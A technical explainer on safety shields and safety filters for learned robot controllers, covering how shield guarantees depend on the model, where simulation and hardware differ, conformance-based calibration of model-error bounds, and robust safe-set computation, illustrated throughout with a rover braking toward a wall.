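# Moving safety shields from simulation to physical robots and updating them in operation

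## What a shield is and what its guarantee assumes

A shield is a program that runs beside a robot's controller and blocks or replaces any action that could lead the robot to break a stated safety rule. To check an action before the robot takes it, the shield needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. Engineers usually take this model from a simulator or write it by hand, and the shield's guarantee is proved only for the model. The guarantee may not hold on a physical robot, because its brakes, motors and sensors, and the floor it moves on, differ from the modelled ones and change with wear. Engineers measure these differences, add safety margins to cover them, and correct the model with data from the robot in operation.

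The controller under a shield is typically a policy, a rule that takes in sensor readings and picks a motor command. Most current policies are neural networks. Reinforcement learning produces them by trial and error. The policy acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Because the trials include crashes, engineers often run them in a simulator, a program that computes the robot's next movements from equations of motion and contact. Penalizing crashes makes them rarer, but as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it does not guarantee that the trained policy will never choose an unsafe action. A shield supplies that guarantee separately from the policy.

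In a recurring example, a rover drives straight at a wall at 1.0 m/s. Every 0.1 s (the control period), its computer picks an action, either "forward", which holds the speed, or "brake", which decelerates the rover at 2.0 m/s². The braking figure comes from the nominal model, meaning the model before any correction from hardware data. The safety rule forbids hitting the wall, but stopping exactly at its face counts as safe.

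### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

The standard way to build a shield for a learned policy comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). It starts with a rule written in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds time to ordinary true-or-false statements. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The rover's rule is G(distance ≥ 0). Rules can also involve timing. The paper's example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry, and whose inflow valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The rover's and tank's rules are both safety rules in the technical sense, meaning that any breach shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour and nothing later can undo it.

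A known algorithm translates such a rule into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads events one at a time and enters a rejecting state as soon as they break the rule. The rover's automaton needs two states, "no collision yet" and "collision". The tank's automaton needs more states because it has to count the seconds since the valve last moved.

A shield also needs a model of the system. In reinforcement learning, this is usually a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. A shield can work with much less than the full MDP. The modeller can drop the rover's battery temperature and final destination because they don't affect whether it hits the wall. If the goal is absolute safety, the modeller also drops the probabilities and keeps only the possible outcomes. Alshiekh and colleagues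 require this simplified model to include every sequence of observations that the real system can produce, and most of the difficulty on hardware comes from meeting that requirement.

The automaton and the model then run in lockstep. Each state of the combined system, called the product, pairs a model state with an automaton state. The environment and the controller play a safety game on the product. The environment picks the next observation from those the model permits, the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if the automaton ever reaches its rejecting state. Treating wind or another vehicle as an opponent covers the worst case without estimating its likelihood.

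The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, an algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force play into the set at the next move. When there are no more states to add, the states outside the set form the winning region. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

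For the rover this takes five passes. Each period of braking removes 0.2 m/s, so a rover braking from 1.0 m/s covers 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 m in successive periods and stops after 0.25 m. The states that the first pass marks as lost include 0.2 m/s with less than 0.01 m left. The second pass adds 0.4 m/s with less than 0.04 m left, and the fifth adds 1.0 m/s with less than 0.25 m left.

The shield follows directly: in each state it allows exactly those actions that keep the play inside the winning region whatever the environment does next. At 1.0 m/s, one more forward step uses up 0.1 m and must leave 0.25 m for braking. The shield therefore allows it only if at least

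0.1 + 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) = 0.35 m

remains. At 0.34 m the rover is still more than three control periods from contact, yet braking is already the only allowed action. The water tank behaves the same way. Its product game has 602 states, and the resulting shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds at up to 2 litres per second with perhaps no outflow.

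Theorem proving leads to the same threshold. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used the prover KeYmaera to show that a wheeled robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only when its distance from the obstacle exceeds v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv). Here v is the speed, b the braking power, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between control decisions. With A set to zero, as for a rover that only holds its speed, the formula reduces to v²/(2b) + εv, which is 0.25 + 0.1 m. Their inequality is strict because they count touching as a collision. The proof covers curved paths and all values of the four symbols, but it doesn't give the value of b for a particular floor.

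### Kinds of shield

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A pre-shield (they call it "preemptive") gives the policy a set of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield ("post-posed") lets the policy choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while post-shielding works with any finished policy, including one already trained in a simulator. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual replacements: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. A policy trained under a post-shield still needs the shield after training, because it may still propose unsafe actions that the shield corrected during training.

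If a gust can always push a drone into a building, a worst-case shield may have no safe action to allow. Probabilistic shields instead keep the MDP's probabilities and compute each action's risk, which is the chance of breaking the rule within some number of steps if the robot takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if the risk stays under a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world where wind displaced a delivery drone with 5% probability per cell. With a threshold of zero, the trained drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it could fly between them, but violations during training increased.

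The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole mission can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, each offering a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 allows the risky action at every step, because the robot could still choose harmless actions from then on. A policy that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield design can remove this difficulty entirely. Suppose chance sends the robot to one of two places with equal probability, each place has an action that surely ends in failure, and the rule tolerates failure with probability 0.5. A policy may then take the fatal action in one of the places but not in both. A shield observes only the place where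 the robot ended up, so it must either interfere with some acceptable policy or let an unacceptable one through. Absolute shields avoid this problem and are, within the assumed model, both safe and as permissive as possible.

For continuous states and actions, control engineers have a counterpart to the shield called a safety filter. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide it into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for intervening when the check fails. The winning region becomes a safe set, which engineers describe by a function h that is zero or positive exactly on the set. For the rover, h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall and v²/(2b) is the braking distance. Under full braking, both distances shrink at rate v, so h stays constant and a rover that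 starts in the safe set remains there. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability would compute the same h. This method finds the largest possible safe set by calculating how close to danger the system must come under the best available control.

Filters based on that method typically switch to the fallback policy at the edge of the safe set. This interferes least but can make the motion jerky. Filters based on control barrier functions, the other main family, solve a small optimization problem at each control step to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Either kind of filter on the rover's computer still needs the extra 0.1 m, because it cannot intervene between control steps.

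### A conditional guarantee

Every shield's guarantee depends on its model being right. An absolute shield guarantees that the robot will never break the rule, provided that the robot starts in the winning region, the shield reads the robot's state correctly, and the model allows for everything the robot and its surroundings can actually do.

The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues shows how the guarantee depends on the model. In their game, the controller wins if the observed behaviour departs from the model. They need this rule because a controller can guarantee safety only in environments that match the model. The automaton can therefore reach its rejecting state only after the model has proved wrong, and the theorem covers only the steps up to that moment. In practice, designers sensibly add fallbacks for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky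 action available, but the theorem does not cover these fallbacks.

The same condition appears across the field. Mitsch and colleagues prove that collisions cannot occur "as long as the robot fits to the model", and add that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing shields typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, which is seldom true in practice. It instead uses a robust MDP, which replaces each set of exact probabilities with a range of possible ones. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey that separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, credits shielding with rigorous constraint satisfaction "under modeled dynamics". On hardware, the formal guarantee therefore needs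 to be accompanied by measurements showing that the robot stays within the model.

A model can differ from the robot in two ways, with opposite results. If it leaves out something the robot can do, the shield will allow unsafe actions, and violations follow. Suppose a damp floor means the rover brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of the 2.0 m/s² in the model. With 0.35 m left before the wall, the shield allows a forward step, which leaves 0.25 m. Stopping from 1.0 m/s now takes 1.0²/(2 × 1.5), or about 0.33 m, so the rover hits the wall at 0.5 m/s even under full braking. The shield's program contains no error, and all its decisions were correct for a rover that brakes at 2.0 m/s².

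Training can make such a gap more dangerous than its size suggests. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy trained on inaccurate dynamics may learn to exploit the inaccuracies. If a simulator overestimates braking, a policy rewarded for speed has an incentive to drive up to the shield's limit, where an error in that limit causes harm.

The opposite mistake is to include behaviour that the robot cannot produce. Suppose a cautious engineer writes a minimum braking power of 1.0 m/s² into the model, while the real rover never brakes at less than 2.0. The threshold rises to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.60 m, and the shield over-blocks: it stops every forward step taken between 0.35 and 0.60 m from the wall, although all of them are safe. The claim that shields interfere as little as possible does not rule this out, because that claim is also relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove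 that for every blocked action there is some system, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which the action would carry a risk, but that system need not be the real robot.

A shield with a poor model can block many safe actions. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) inferred models from a system's recorded behaviour. They found that, early on, a standard inference algorithm often marked safe actions as unsafe, which prevented the exploration that would have improved the model. They had to change both the algorithm and the shield to allow untried actions.

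The same model can cause both over-blocking and violations, for example if it underestimates the robot's braking and leaves out a slope. A margin that covers more possible behaviour can reduce violations but also tends to increase over-blocking, so a designer has to know where the model and the robot differ and by how much.

### Where models and robots differ

For a shield, the sources of mismatch fall under dynamics, delay, disturbance, sensing and discretization.

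Dynamics covers how the machine responds to a command. *Physical AI* (2026) lists errors in mass, inertia, friction, compliance (how far parts flex under load), motor gains, torque limits and backlash (the play between gears). Typical symptoms are overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slip. Contact is especially hard to model accurately. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a project on robotic grasping, explains that simulators mostly treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, because modelling deformation and varying friction would take too much computing time. The rover's model represents all of this with a single number, the braking deceleration of 2.0 m/s².

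Delay is the time between an event and the robot's response to it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, lists actuator latency among the effects that simulation engines only partly capture. In Mitsch and colleagues' formula, ε is meant to include sensor delay, computing time and actuator delay, but the rover's 0.1 s covers only the control period. At 1.0 m/s, the rover travels another 0.05 m before responding for every additional 0.05 s of delay.

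Disturbances are forces from outside the machine, such as wind, a push or gravity on a slope. A floor that slopes down toward the wall by three degrees reduces the rover's braking by about 0.5 m/s², which is enough to cause the collision described above even on a dry surface.

The guarantee requires the shield to read the robot's state correctly, and sensing errors break this requirement. *Closing the Reality Gap* mentions camera calibration, changing light and hidden objects as sources of error. If the rover's range sensor reports 0.36 m when the true distance is 0.33 m, the shield allows a forward step that leaves 0.23 m, less than the 0.25 m the rover needs to brake. An obstacle missing from the model is a more serious problem. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object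 correctly.

The modeller introduces a mismatch by discretizing. A shield with finitely many states has to sort continuous measurements into cells, and Pranger and Könighofer leave the sorting function to the user. Suppose the cells are 0.1 m wide and the shield treats every distance in a cell as the cell's midpoint. It then treats a rover 0.31 m from the wall as if it were 0.35 m away and lets it go forward, and the rover hits the wall at 0.4 m/s. Using the cell's near edge instead prevents that collision but also blocks safe forward steps between 0.35 and 0.40 m.

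Time steps can cause similar errors. Many simulators use coarse time steps to save computation, and the order of updates within each step affects the result. Suppose the rover's true braking distance is 0.25 m. With steps of 0.1 s, a simulator that updates the speed before moving the rover gives 0.20 m, while one that moves the rover first gives 0.30 m. A shield built from the simulator that gives 0.20 m would allow the rover to move forward from 0.30 m away and cause collisions, even if every physical parameter in the simulator were exact.

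## Measuring how the robot differs from the shield's model

Calibration replaces guesses about these mismatches with measurements. An engineer chooses the quantities the safety rule depends on, runs the robot in ways that exercise them, and fits the model's parameters to the recordings. Control engineers call this system identification. A shield also needs a bound on the fitted model's remaining error, because its guarantee depends on the worst behaviour the model allows.

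For the rover, the quantities to measure are how hard it brakes and how far its range sensor misreads the distance to the wall. The tests have to include the manoeuvres that the shield will command. The fallback policy brakes fully from 1.0 m/s, and a log of gentle driving is little help in predicting how the rover will respond. The rover can make these stops on open floor, well away from any wall.

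In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied these steps to a car's hydraulic disc brake on a test bench. The quantity of interest was braking torque, which depends on the hydraulic pressure and on the friction between pad and disc. They recorded eight hard stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h, varying the disc's temperature and whether it was dry, wet or corroded. When they fitted their model's six unknown coefficients to each stop separately, the coefficient for pressure build-up ranged from 2.2 to 4.1. Fitting the model to six stops at once gave a mean-square pressure error almost eight times that of the worst separate fit. No single set of coefficients described the brake in all conditions, so they kept the joint fit and calibrated bounds around it.

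### Average error and worst-case error

The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the parameters that minimize the average squared difference between prediction and measurement. Suppose three of the rover's stops show decelerations of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 m/s². The best single value is 2.0, which is already the nominal model's figure, so the fit leaves the model unchanged. But the stop at 1.8 m/s² took 0.28 m, and the shield allows for only 0.25 m. Recording more stops would estimate the average more precisely but would not make the weak stops shorter.

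Conformance is stricter and requires every recorded behaviour to lie inside the set of behaviours that the model predicts. Instead of a single trajectory, the model therefore has to predict a reachable set, which contains all the outputs it could produce given its uncertainties. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares three versions of conformance. Reachset conformance, the weakest, requires each measurement to lie in the reachable set for its time step. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to reproduce the whole recorded sequence. Simulation conformance requires the run to reproduce the robot's internal states as well, so it needs measurements of those states.

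Their pendulum example shows the difference between reachset and trace conformance. A disturbance at the first step moves a resting pendulum to either +a or −a, where it stays. Both positions are therefore reachable at step one and at step two. A recording that jumps from +a to −a between those steps would pass the reachset test, although no run of the model makes that jump. Reachset conformance is enough for a rule like the rover's, because if the model can never reach the wall, neither can a robot whose outputs always stay inside the model's reachable sets. Rules about the order of events generally need trace conformance.

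### Reachset-conformant identification

Many models can satisfy the containment requirement, including a useless one that permits every conceivable motion. A shield built on that model would block everything. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, therefore look for the conformant model with the smallest reachable sets:

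minimize over P: Σₘ ∫ ‖Rₘ(t)‖ dt

subject to: yₘ(t) ∈ Rₘ(t) for every test m and every time t.

Here yₘ(t) is the output measured in test m, and Rₘ(t) is the set the model predicts from the same starting state and inputs. The size ‖Rₘ(t)‖ is the sum of the side lengths of the tightest box around the set. P contains the unknown parameters, including the sizes of the disturbances the model allows.

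The problem is much easier for a linear model, because the effects of inputs and disturbances add up. The engineer subtracts the nominal prediction from each measurement, and the remaining errors from all tests must fit inside one set. Liu and colleagues describe the disturbances with zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes built by adding line segments together. If the directions of the segments are fixed and only their lengths and the zonotope's centre are unknown, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with very many constraints.

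They tried this on a Schunk LWA-4P, a physical robot arm with six joints and a controller that runs every 4 ms. The arm made random movements for 33 minutes and 20 seconds. They treated every sampling instant as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint, and the program still ran within seconds. Starting a new test at every instant suits a shield because a shield also makes a new prediction from the current state at every control step.

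The same data were used for six models of increasing detail. The simplest contained only the arm's mechanics, while the most detailed added the program that estimates joint velocity and a delay of one sample in each direction. All six could be made conformant, but the size of the disturbance they needed varied widely. For the first joint, the simplest model needed an unexplained acceleration of up to 2.20 rad/s² in either direction, and the most detailed needed only 0.76. A model that leaves out a mechanism can still be conformant, but it needs a larger disturbance set, which makes the shield over-block more.

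In the next experiment, Liu and colleagues used the models to choose controller gains, which set how strongly the arm corrects its errors. The models without delay led to gains so high that the real arm became unstable, even though those models' predicted sets contained every recorded movement. They explain that reachset conformance does not carry stability over from model to robot, and that the recorded movements had not excited the dynamics that the high gains brought out. To fix this, they run the robot with the new controller and check whether the new recordings still lie inside the predicted sets. If not, they add the recordings to the data, solve again and repeat the check. With the most detailed model, the first pass was enough on all six joints.

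A shield also changes how the robot moves, because it interrupts the policy with hard braking the policy might never have chosen. Tests run before the shield was installed may include little hard braking, so the engineer should repeat them with the shield running.

An unmodelled delay on the rover can similarly be mistaken for weak brakes. Suppose the rover decelerates at 2.0 m/s² but starts braking 0.05 s late. From 1.0 m/s it travels 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 m before stopping. An engineer who computes the deceleration from speed and stopping distance alone gets 1.0² / (2 × 0.30), or 1.67 m/s². The same calculation gives 1.43 m/s² from 0.5 m/s, so a deceleration range measured at one speed would be wrong at another. The engineer can avoid this error by measuring deceleration from the moment the wheels begin to slow and recording the delay separately.

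### What the number of tests guarantees

In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues gave each of the six coefficients an uncertainty bound and used a linear program to find the bounds that gave the smallest reachable sets containing six of the stops. The program set three of the bounds to zero, including both friction bounds, and accounted for the torque errors with an allowance on the torque reading instead. Because it minimizes the size of the sets and does not identify physical causes, a bound on one coefficient may compensate for an error somewhere else. The resulting model's reachable sets also contained the two stops that they had held back.

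Two successful checks are weak evidence about the next stop. The paper proves a more general result: if the program calibrates p bounds on n tests, the probability that the model contains an entire new test is, on average over possible sets of test data,

at least 1 − p / (n + 1).

With six bounds and six tests, this comes to 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. According to the paper, a useful guarantee would take considerably more tests, with different braking commands as well as different conditions.

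An average over possible data sets can hide one that gives poor coverage, so Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also bound the chance of recording such a data set. In their pendulum example, five bounds calibrated on 500 recordings cover a new recording with probability at least 95%, and the chance that this claim is wrong is below one in a million. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings. They also repeated the calibration 2,400 times in simulation, using smaller data sets and 99% confidence. Coverage fell below the stated level in five cases, while the theorem allowed for up to 24.

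Every extra bound requires more tests, which limits how detailed the description of uncertainty can be. For a KUKA industrial arm, the obvious choice would have needed at least 24 bounds. Simplifications, including the assumption that the measured starting states were accurate, reduced this to 7 for reachset and trace conformance and 13 for simulation conformance.

These results assume that the tests are independent draws from the conditions in which the robot will later work. (The result for the average needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the tests, including the new one, carries no information.) The 497,880 tests per joint on the Schunk arm are not independent, because neighbouring tests share nearly all their samples. Using that number in the formula would give a coverage close to 100%, which the data do not support. The number of separate movements is a safer count.

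The guarantee also covers only the sensor readings. If a range sensor always reads 0.03 m too far, a model can contain every reading and still put the wall in the wrong place, so an engineer has to check the sensor against an independent measurement.

### Mismatch that grows with speed

A single bound for all conditions works poorly when the error depends on how the robot moves. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, met this problem with AIREC, a humanoid robot that they trained in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. In the simulator, each joint's torque followed an ideal law,

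τ = K_p(θ_cmd − θ) − K_d θ̇,

which acts like a spring pulling the joint from its angle θ towards the commanded angle, with damping against its velocity θ̇. The physical robot used a cascade of impedance controllers, which regulate how a joint yields to outside forces, and the team did not know their exact equations.

Torques and joint positions on the robot diverged from those in the simulator, and the gap widened as the joints moved faster. The team therefore slowed the robot down, replaying the simulated movements at 10 Hz, a third of the rate used in training. AIREC lifted a 15 kg mannequin into the wheelchair this way, but the same trajectory did not always give the same outcome, and some attempts failed. The policy could not react to what happened during these fixed replays, so they did not test how it would have handled the mismatch on its own.

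On such a robot, a bound measured during slow movement would be too small at full speed, so the shield could allow violations. A bound measured at full speed would cover all speeds, but the shield would block some slow movements unnecessarily. The engineer can let the bound grow with speed, which requires tests at several speeds, or cap the speed and test up to the cap. An engineer who caps the speed must also have the shield enforce the cap, because the bound no longer holds above it.

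How much the model's errors matter also depends on the safety rule. In the rollout that Miller and colleagues plotted, the real joints followed their commanded positions with only a small lag, but the torques differed substantially from the simulated ones. A shield that keeps the arms out of a forbidden space might therefore need only a modest correction to the simulator's model, while one that limits how hard the robot presses on a patient would depend on the model's torque predictions, which were the least accurate.

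### Randomized, hand-set and fitted ranges

Many simulation-trained policies already come with a list of parameter ranges, which a designer might want to reuse for the shield. These ranges come from domain randomization, which trains a policy in many variants of the simulator so that it learns to cope with differences. The variants can change what the robot senses, such as lighting, textures and camera position, or properties that affect how it moves, such as mass and friction.

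The engineer picks these ranges to make training work. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) notes that randomizing too many features too heavily can destabilize training, so the engineer may narrow the ranges regardless of how the robot really behaves. The survey also describes Automatic Domain Randomization, which removes the manual tuning and makes the simulated environments harder as the policy improves. Its final ranges reflect what the policy has learned to handle. Neither manual tuning nor Automatic Domain Randomization compares the ranges with measurements from the robot.

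Suppose the rover's policy trained well with braking between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². A shield built on that range would be unsafe on a floor where the rover brakes at 1.6 m/s². Widening the range to 1.0–3.0 m/s² might produce a more robust policy, but it would make the shield block more actions than necessary. Training alone doesn't guarantee safety, even when the range contains the robot's true braking. It draws values at random and rewards good average results, so a policy can still crash at a few of them. A shield has to be safe for every value in its model-error set.

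Randomization also covers only the features that the engineer chooses to vary. Miller and colleagues varied the simulated person's mass from 11 to 33 kg, along with starting positions and goals, but they kept the torque law fixed, and the mismatch that forced them to slow the robot down was in that law.

An engineer can set ranges by hand specifically for a shield, before the robot exists, and can include conditions too dangerous to test, but choosing the width of the ranges is difficult. In set-membership identification, an older approach, the engineer fixes the size of the errors in advance, and the method looks for all parameter values consistent with the data. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers who had earlier applied this approach to real robot arms often found no consistent values and had to enlarge the assumed errors by hand. Recorded data can reveal a range that is too narrow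 in this way, but a range that is too wide fits all the data and causes over-blocking.

Ranges fitted to hardware logs are just wide enough to account for the recordings, and they come with a coverage estimate if the tests are suitable. They have no basis beyond the tested conditions, so it is sensible to start from the fitted range and extend it by judgement for conditions that the tests left out. The engineer should record the fitted range and the extension separately, since only the fitted range is based on measurements.

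### Safe sets for a robot with a payload

*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) uses a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4, to compare safe sets computed with and without an allowance for model error. The robot carried a payload and had to stay inside a rectangular area while driving at constant speed. The controller could only choose how fast to turn.

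They first recorded 120 drives of about five seconds each with random steering, then trained five neural networks to predict the robot's motion. They used the networks' average prediction as the nominal model and their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For each state and steering command, the model-error set extended three standard deviations of the networks' outputs to either side of the average, so it was larger where the networks disagreed more. They then used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the largest safe set under the worst error in the model-error set.

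The team first tried the method on a simulated pendulum, where they could compute the true safe set. With 300 training samples, the safe set based on the average prediction alone included unsafe states, while the set that allowed for the networks' disagreement lay entirely inside the true one. They also tried conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a bound from errors on held-out data. It gave a single bound for all states. The largest errors anywhere determined this bound, making it so wide that no state counted as safe.

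Two runs on the physical robot started inside the safe set computed from the average prediction, and the robot left the area under the safety controller computed with that set. Two more runs started from nearby states inside the smaller set that allowed for model error, and the robot stayed in the area. The runs don't compare the two controllers directly, because their starting states differed, but the first two show that the larger set contained states from which its own controller could not keep the robot in the area.

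A further test compared the learned model with the Dubins car, a standard simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and reaches any commanded turning rate instantly. From the same starting state, the robot drove straight ahead until a safety filter took over the steering. The filter based on the Dubins car intervened too late, and the robot eventually left the area. With the filter based on the learned model and its error bound, the robot turned earlier and stayed inside. Unlike the Dubins car, the learned model includes the robot's actual turning rate and was trained with the payload. The paper reports no run without the payload, so the test does not show how much of the difference came from the load and how much from the turning dynamics missing from the Dubins car.

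This evidence comes from hardware, but from only a handful of runs. The paper proves that the computed set is safe if the real model error always stays within the assumed bounds. It does not prove that three standard deviations are enough to contain that error, and the paper acknowledges that its bounds may not reflect the real errors accurately. Five networks trained on the same drives can agree and all be wrong, especially in situations that the drives never reached.

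### The rover's measured ranges

Suppose an engineer records 99 full stops from 1.0 m/s on the laboratory floor and checks the range sensor against a tape measure. The rover's deceleration lies between 1.6 and 2.2 m/s², and its position error reaches 0.03 m. If the nominal value of 2.0 m/s² stays at the centre, the smallest symmetric set that contains every stop is 2.0 ± 0.4 m/s², which includes decelerations from 2.2 to 2.4 m/s² that no test produced. Moving the centre gives a tighter fit, 1.9 ± 0.3 m/s². Only the lower end matters for stopping before the wall, and it is 1.6 m/s² in both sets.

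At the lower end of the measured deceleration range, 1.6 m/s², the rover needs 0.31 m to stop. The nominal shield reserves only 0.25 m for braking, so the rover would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s. The next section uses the two measured ranges to calculate a margin that prevents this.

The tests also limit the chance that the next stop falls below 1.6 m/s². If the next stop is exchangeable with the recorded ones, each of the 100 stops is equally likely to be the weakest, so that chance is at most 1%. Over a thousand such stops, up to ten could be expected to fall below 1.6 m/s², and the calculation does not limit how far below.

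It also applies only to the same floor, load and state of wear. On the damp floor in the earlier example, the rover brakes at 1.5 m/s², which is outside the measured range and could not be predicted from the 99 dry stops. A three-degree slope towards the wall would reduce the weakest recorded braking from 1.6 to about 1.1 m/s². A quarter more mass reduces 1.6 to 1.28 m/s² if the force of the brakes limits the deceleration, but hardly changes it if the grip of the tyres is the limit. Tests with an empty rover may not reveal which limit applies.

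Unfamiliar conditions can also introduce an effect that the model lacks. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024), models calibrated on ten tests of a robot contained all the measurements at three speeds not used in the calibration, 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175. At a fourth, 0.25, the models did not capture the robot's behaviour well because its mounting tilted, a problem that could not be seen from the results at the three lower speeds.

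Wear and maintenance change the robot after testing. A 5% loss of braking would reduce the rover's lower limit from 1.6 to 1.52 m/s². Software updates can also change how the robot behaves. When Lützow and colleagues doubled one gain in the brake's pressure controller, the next recorded stop fell outside the previously calibrated set for part of the interval between 0.2 and 0.4 s.

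## Building a shield for bounded disturbances and model errors

The nominal model predicts a single next state from the robot's state x and action u. To use the measured ranges, the engineer adds a third input, the disturbance d, and writes the next state as f(x, u, d). The disturbance represents both outside forces, such as wind, and errors in the model, and it can take any value in the model-error set D. For the rover, d is a braking deceleration between 1.6 and 2.2 m/s².

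### The robust fixed point

The shield still comes from a safety game, but the environment now also picks d. Let X be the set of states that obey the safety rule, and start with C₀ = X. The algorithm then repeats one operation:

Cₖ₊₁ = {x ∈ X : there is an action u such that f(x, u, d) ∈ Cₖ for every d ∈ D}.

C₁ contains the states from which the controller can guarantee safety for one step, C₂ those from which it can guarantee safety for two, and so on. The sets can therefore only shrink. When a pass removes nothing, the algorithm has reached a fixed point. From every remaining state, some action keeps the system in the set under every disturbance in D. This set is the robust winning region, and the shield follows from it as before.

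It is also the largest set that is safe against D. Suppose a controller can keep the robot inside a set S of safe states despite every disturbance in D. S lies inside C₀. If S lies inside Cₖ, each state in S has an action that leads back into S, and therefore into Cₖ, so the next pass keeps that state. No pass removes a state of S, so the final set contains all of it. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) proves that disturbances can force the system from states outside the largest set into an unsafe state within a finite number of steps.

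With continuous states, the sets may keep shrinking indefinitely. An engineer who stops early keeps some states that a later pass would have removed, so the shield is unsafe. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) describes an alternative that starts from a small invariant set and enlarges it. Every intermediate set is invariant, so if the engineer stops early, the shield is still safe but allows fewer actions than it could.

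The order of "some u, for every d" matters because the controller must choose an action before it knows the disturbance. Suppose a drone must stay within 0.5 m of a mark, and at each step a gust moves it 1 m to the left or right. If the controller knew the direction first, it could command the opposite movement and hold its position. Otherwise, any command leaves the drone at one of two positions 2 m apart, and the permitted zone is only 1 m wide. Under the reversed order, "for every d, some u", every position in the zone would count as safe, although none is. For the rover the order makes no difference, because braking is the best action at every deceleration in D.

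### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The control-engineering version replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a state is safe with a number. Let g(x) be a margin that is zero or positive wherever the safety rule holds, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from x, under the best control and the worst disturbance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write this for discrete time steps as

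V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest robust safe set. The maximum over u stands outside the minimum over d, which is "some u, for every d" again. In continuous time the same condition becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, solve it backwards in time, starting from V = g and continuing until V stops changing. With signs chosen so that positive values are safe, it reads

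0 = min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) }.

Here f is the rate of change of the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. The first term keeps V from exceeding the present margin. Wherever V is below that margin, the second term must be zero. Once V stops changing with t, the best action against the worst disturbance therefore holds V constant in those states.

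For the rover, the solution is V = s − v²/(2 × 1.6), where s is the distance to the wall. If the rover brakes with deceleration a, V changes at the rate −v + va/1.6. This rate is zero for the weakest braking in D and positive for stronger braking. The formula is the same as for the nominal safe set, with 1.6 in place of 2.0.

Most systems have no such formula, and the standard solver stores V on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the quadcopter that Herbert and colleagues consider, which has ten state variables, a grid with fifty points per variable has about 10¹⁷ points. At their estimate of a millisecond per point, the calculation would take about three million years. Near hover, the model splits into three independent parts, two with four variables and one with two. Each four-variable part took about 1.6 hours to solve on a 2015 laptop. Solving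 first on a coarse grid and refining the result reduced this to less than two and a half minutes each.

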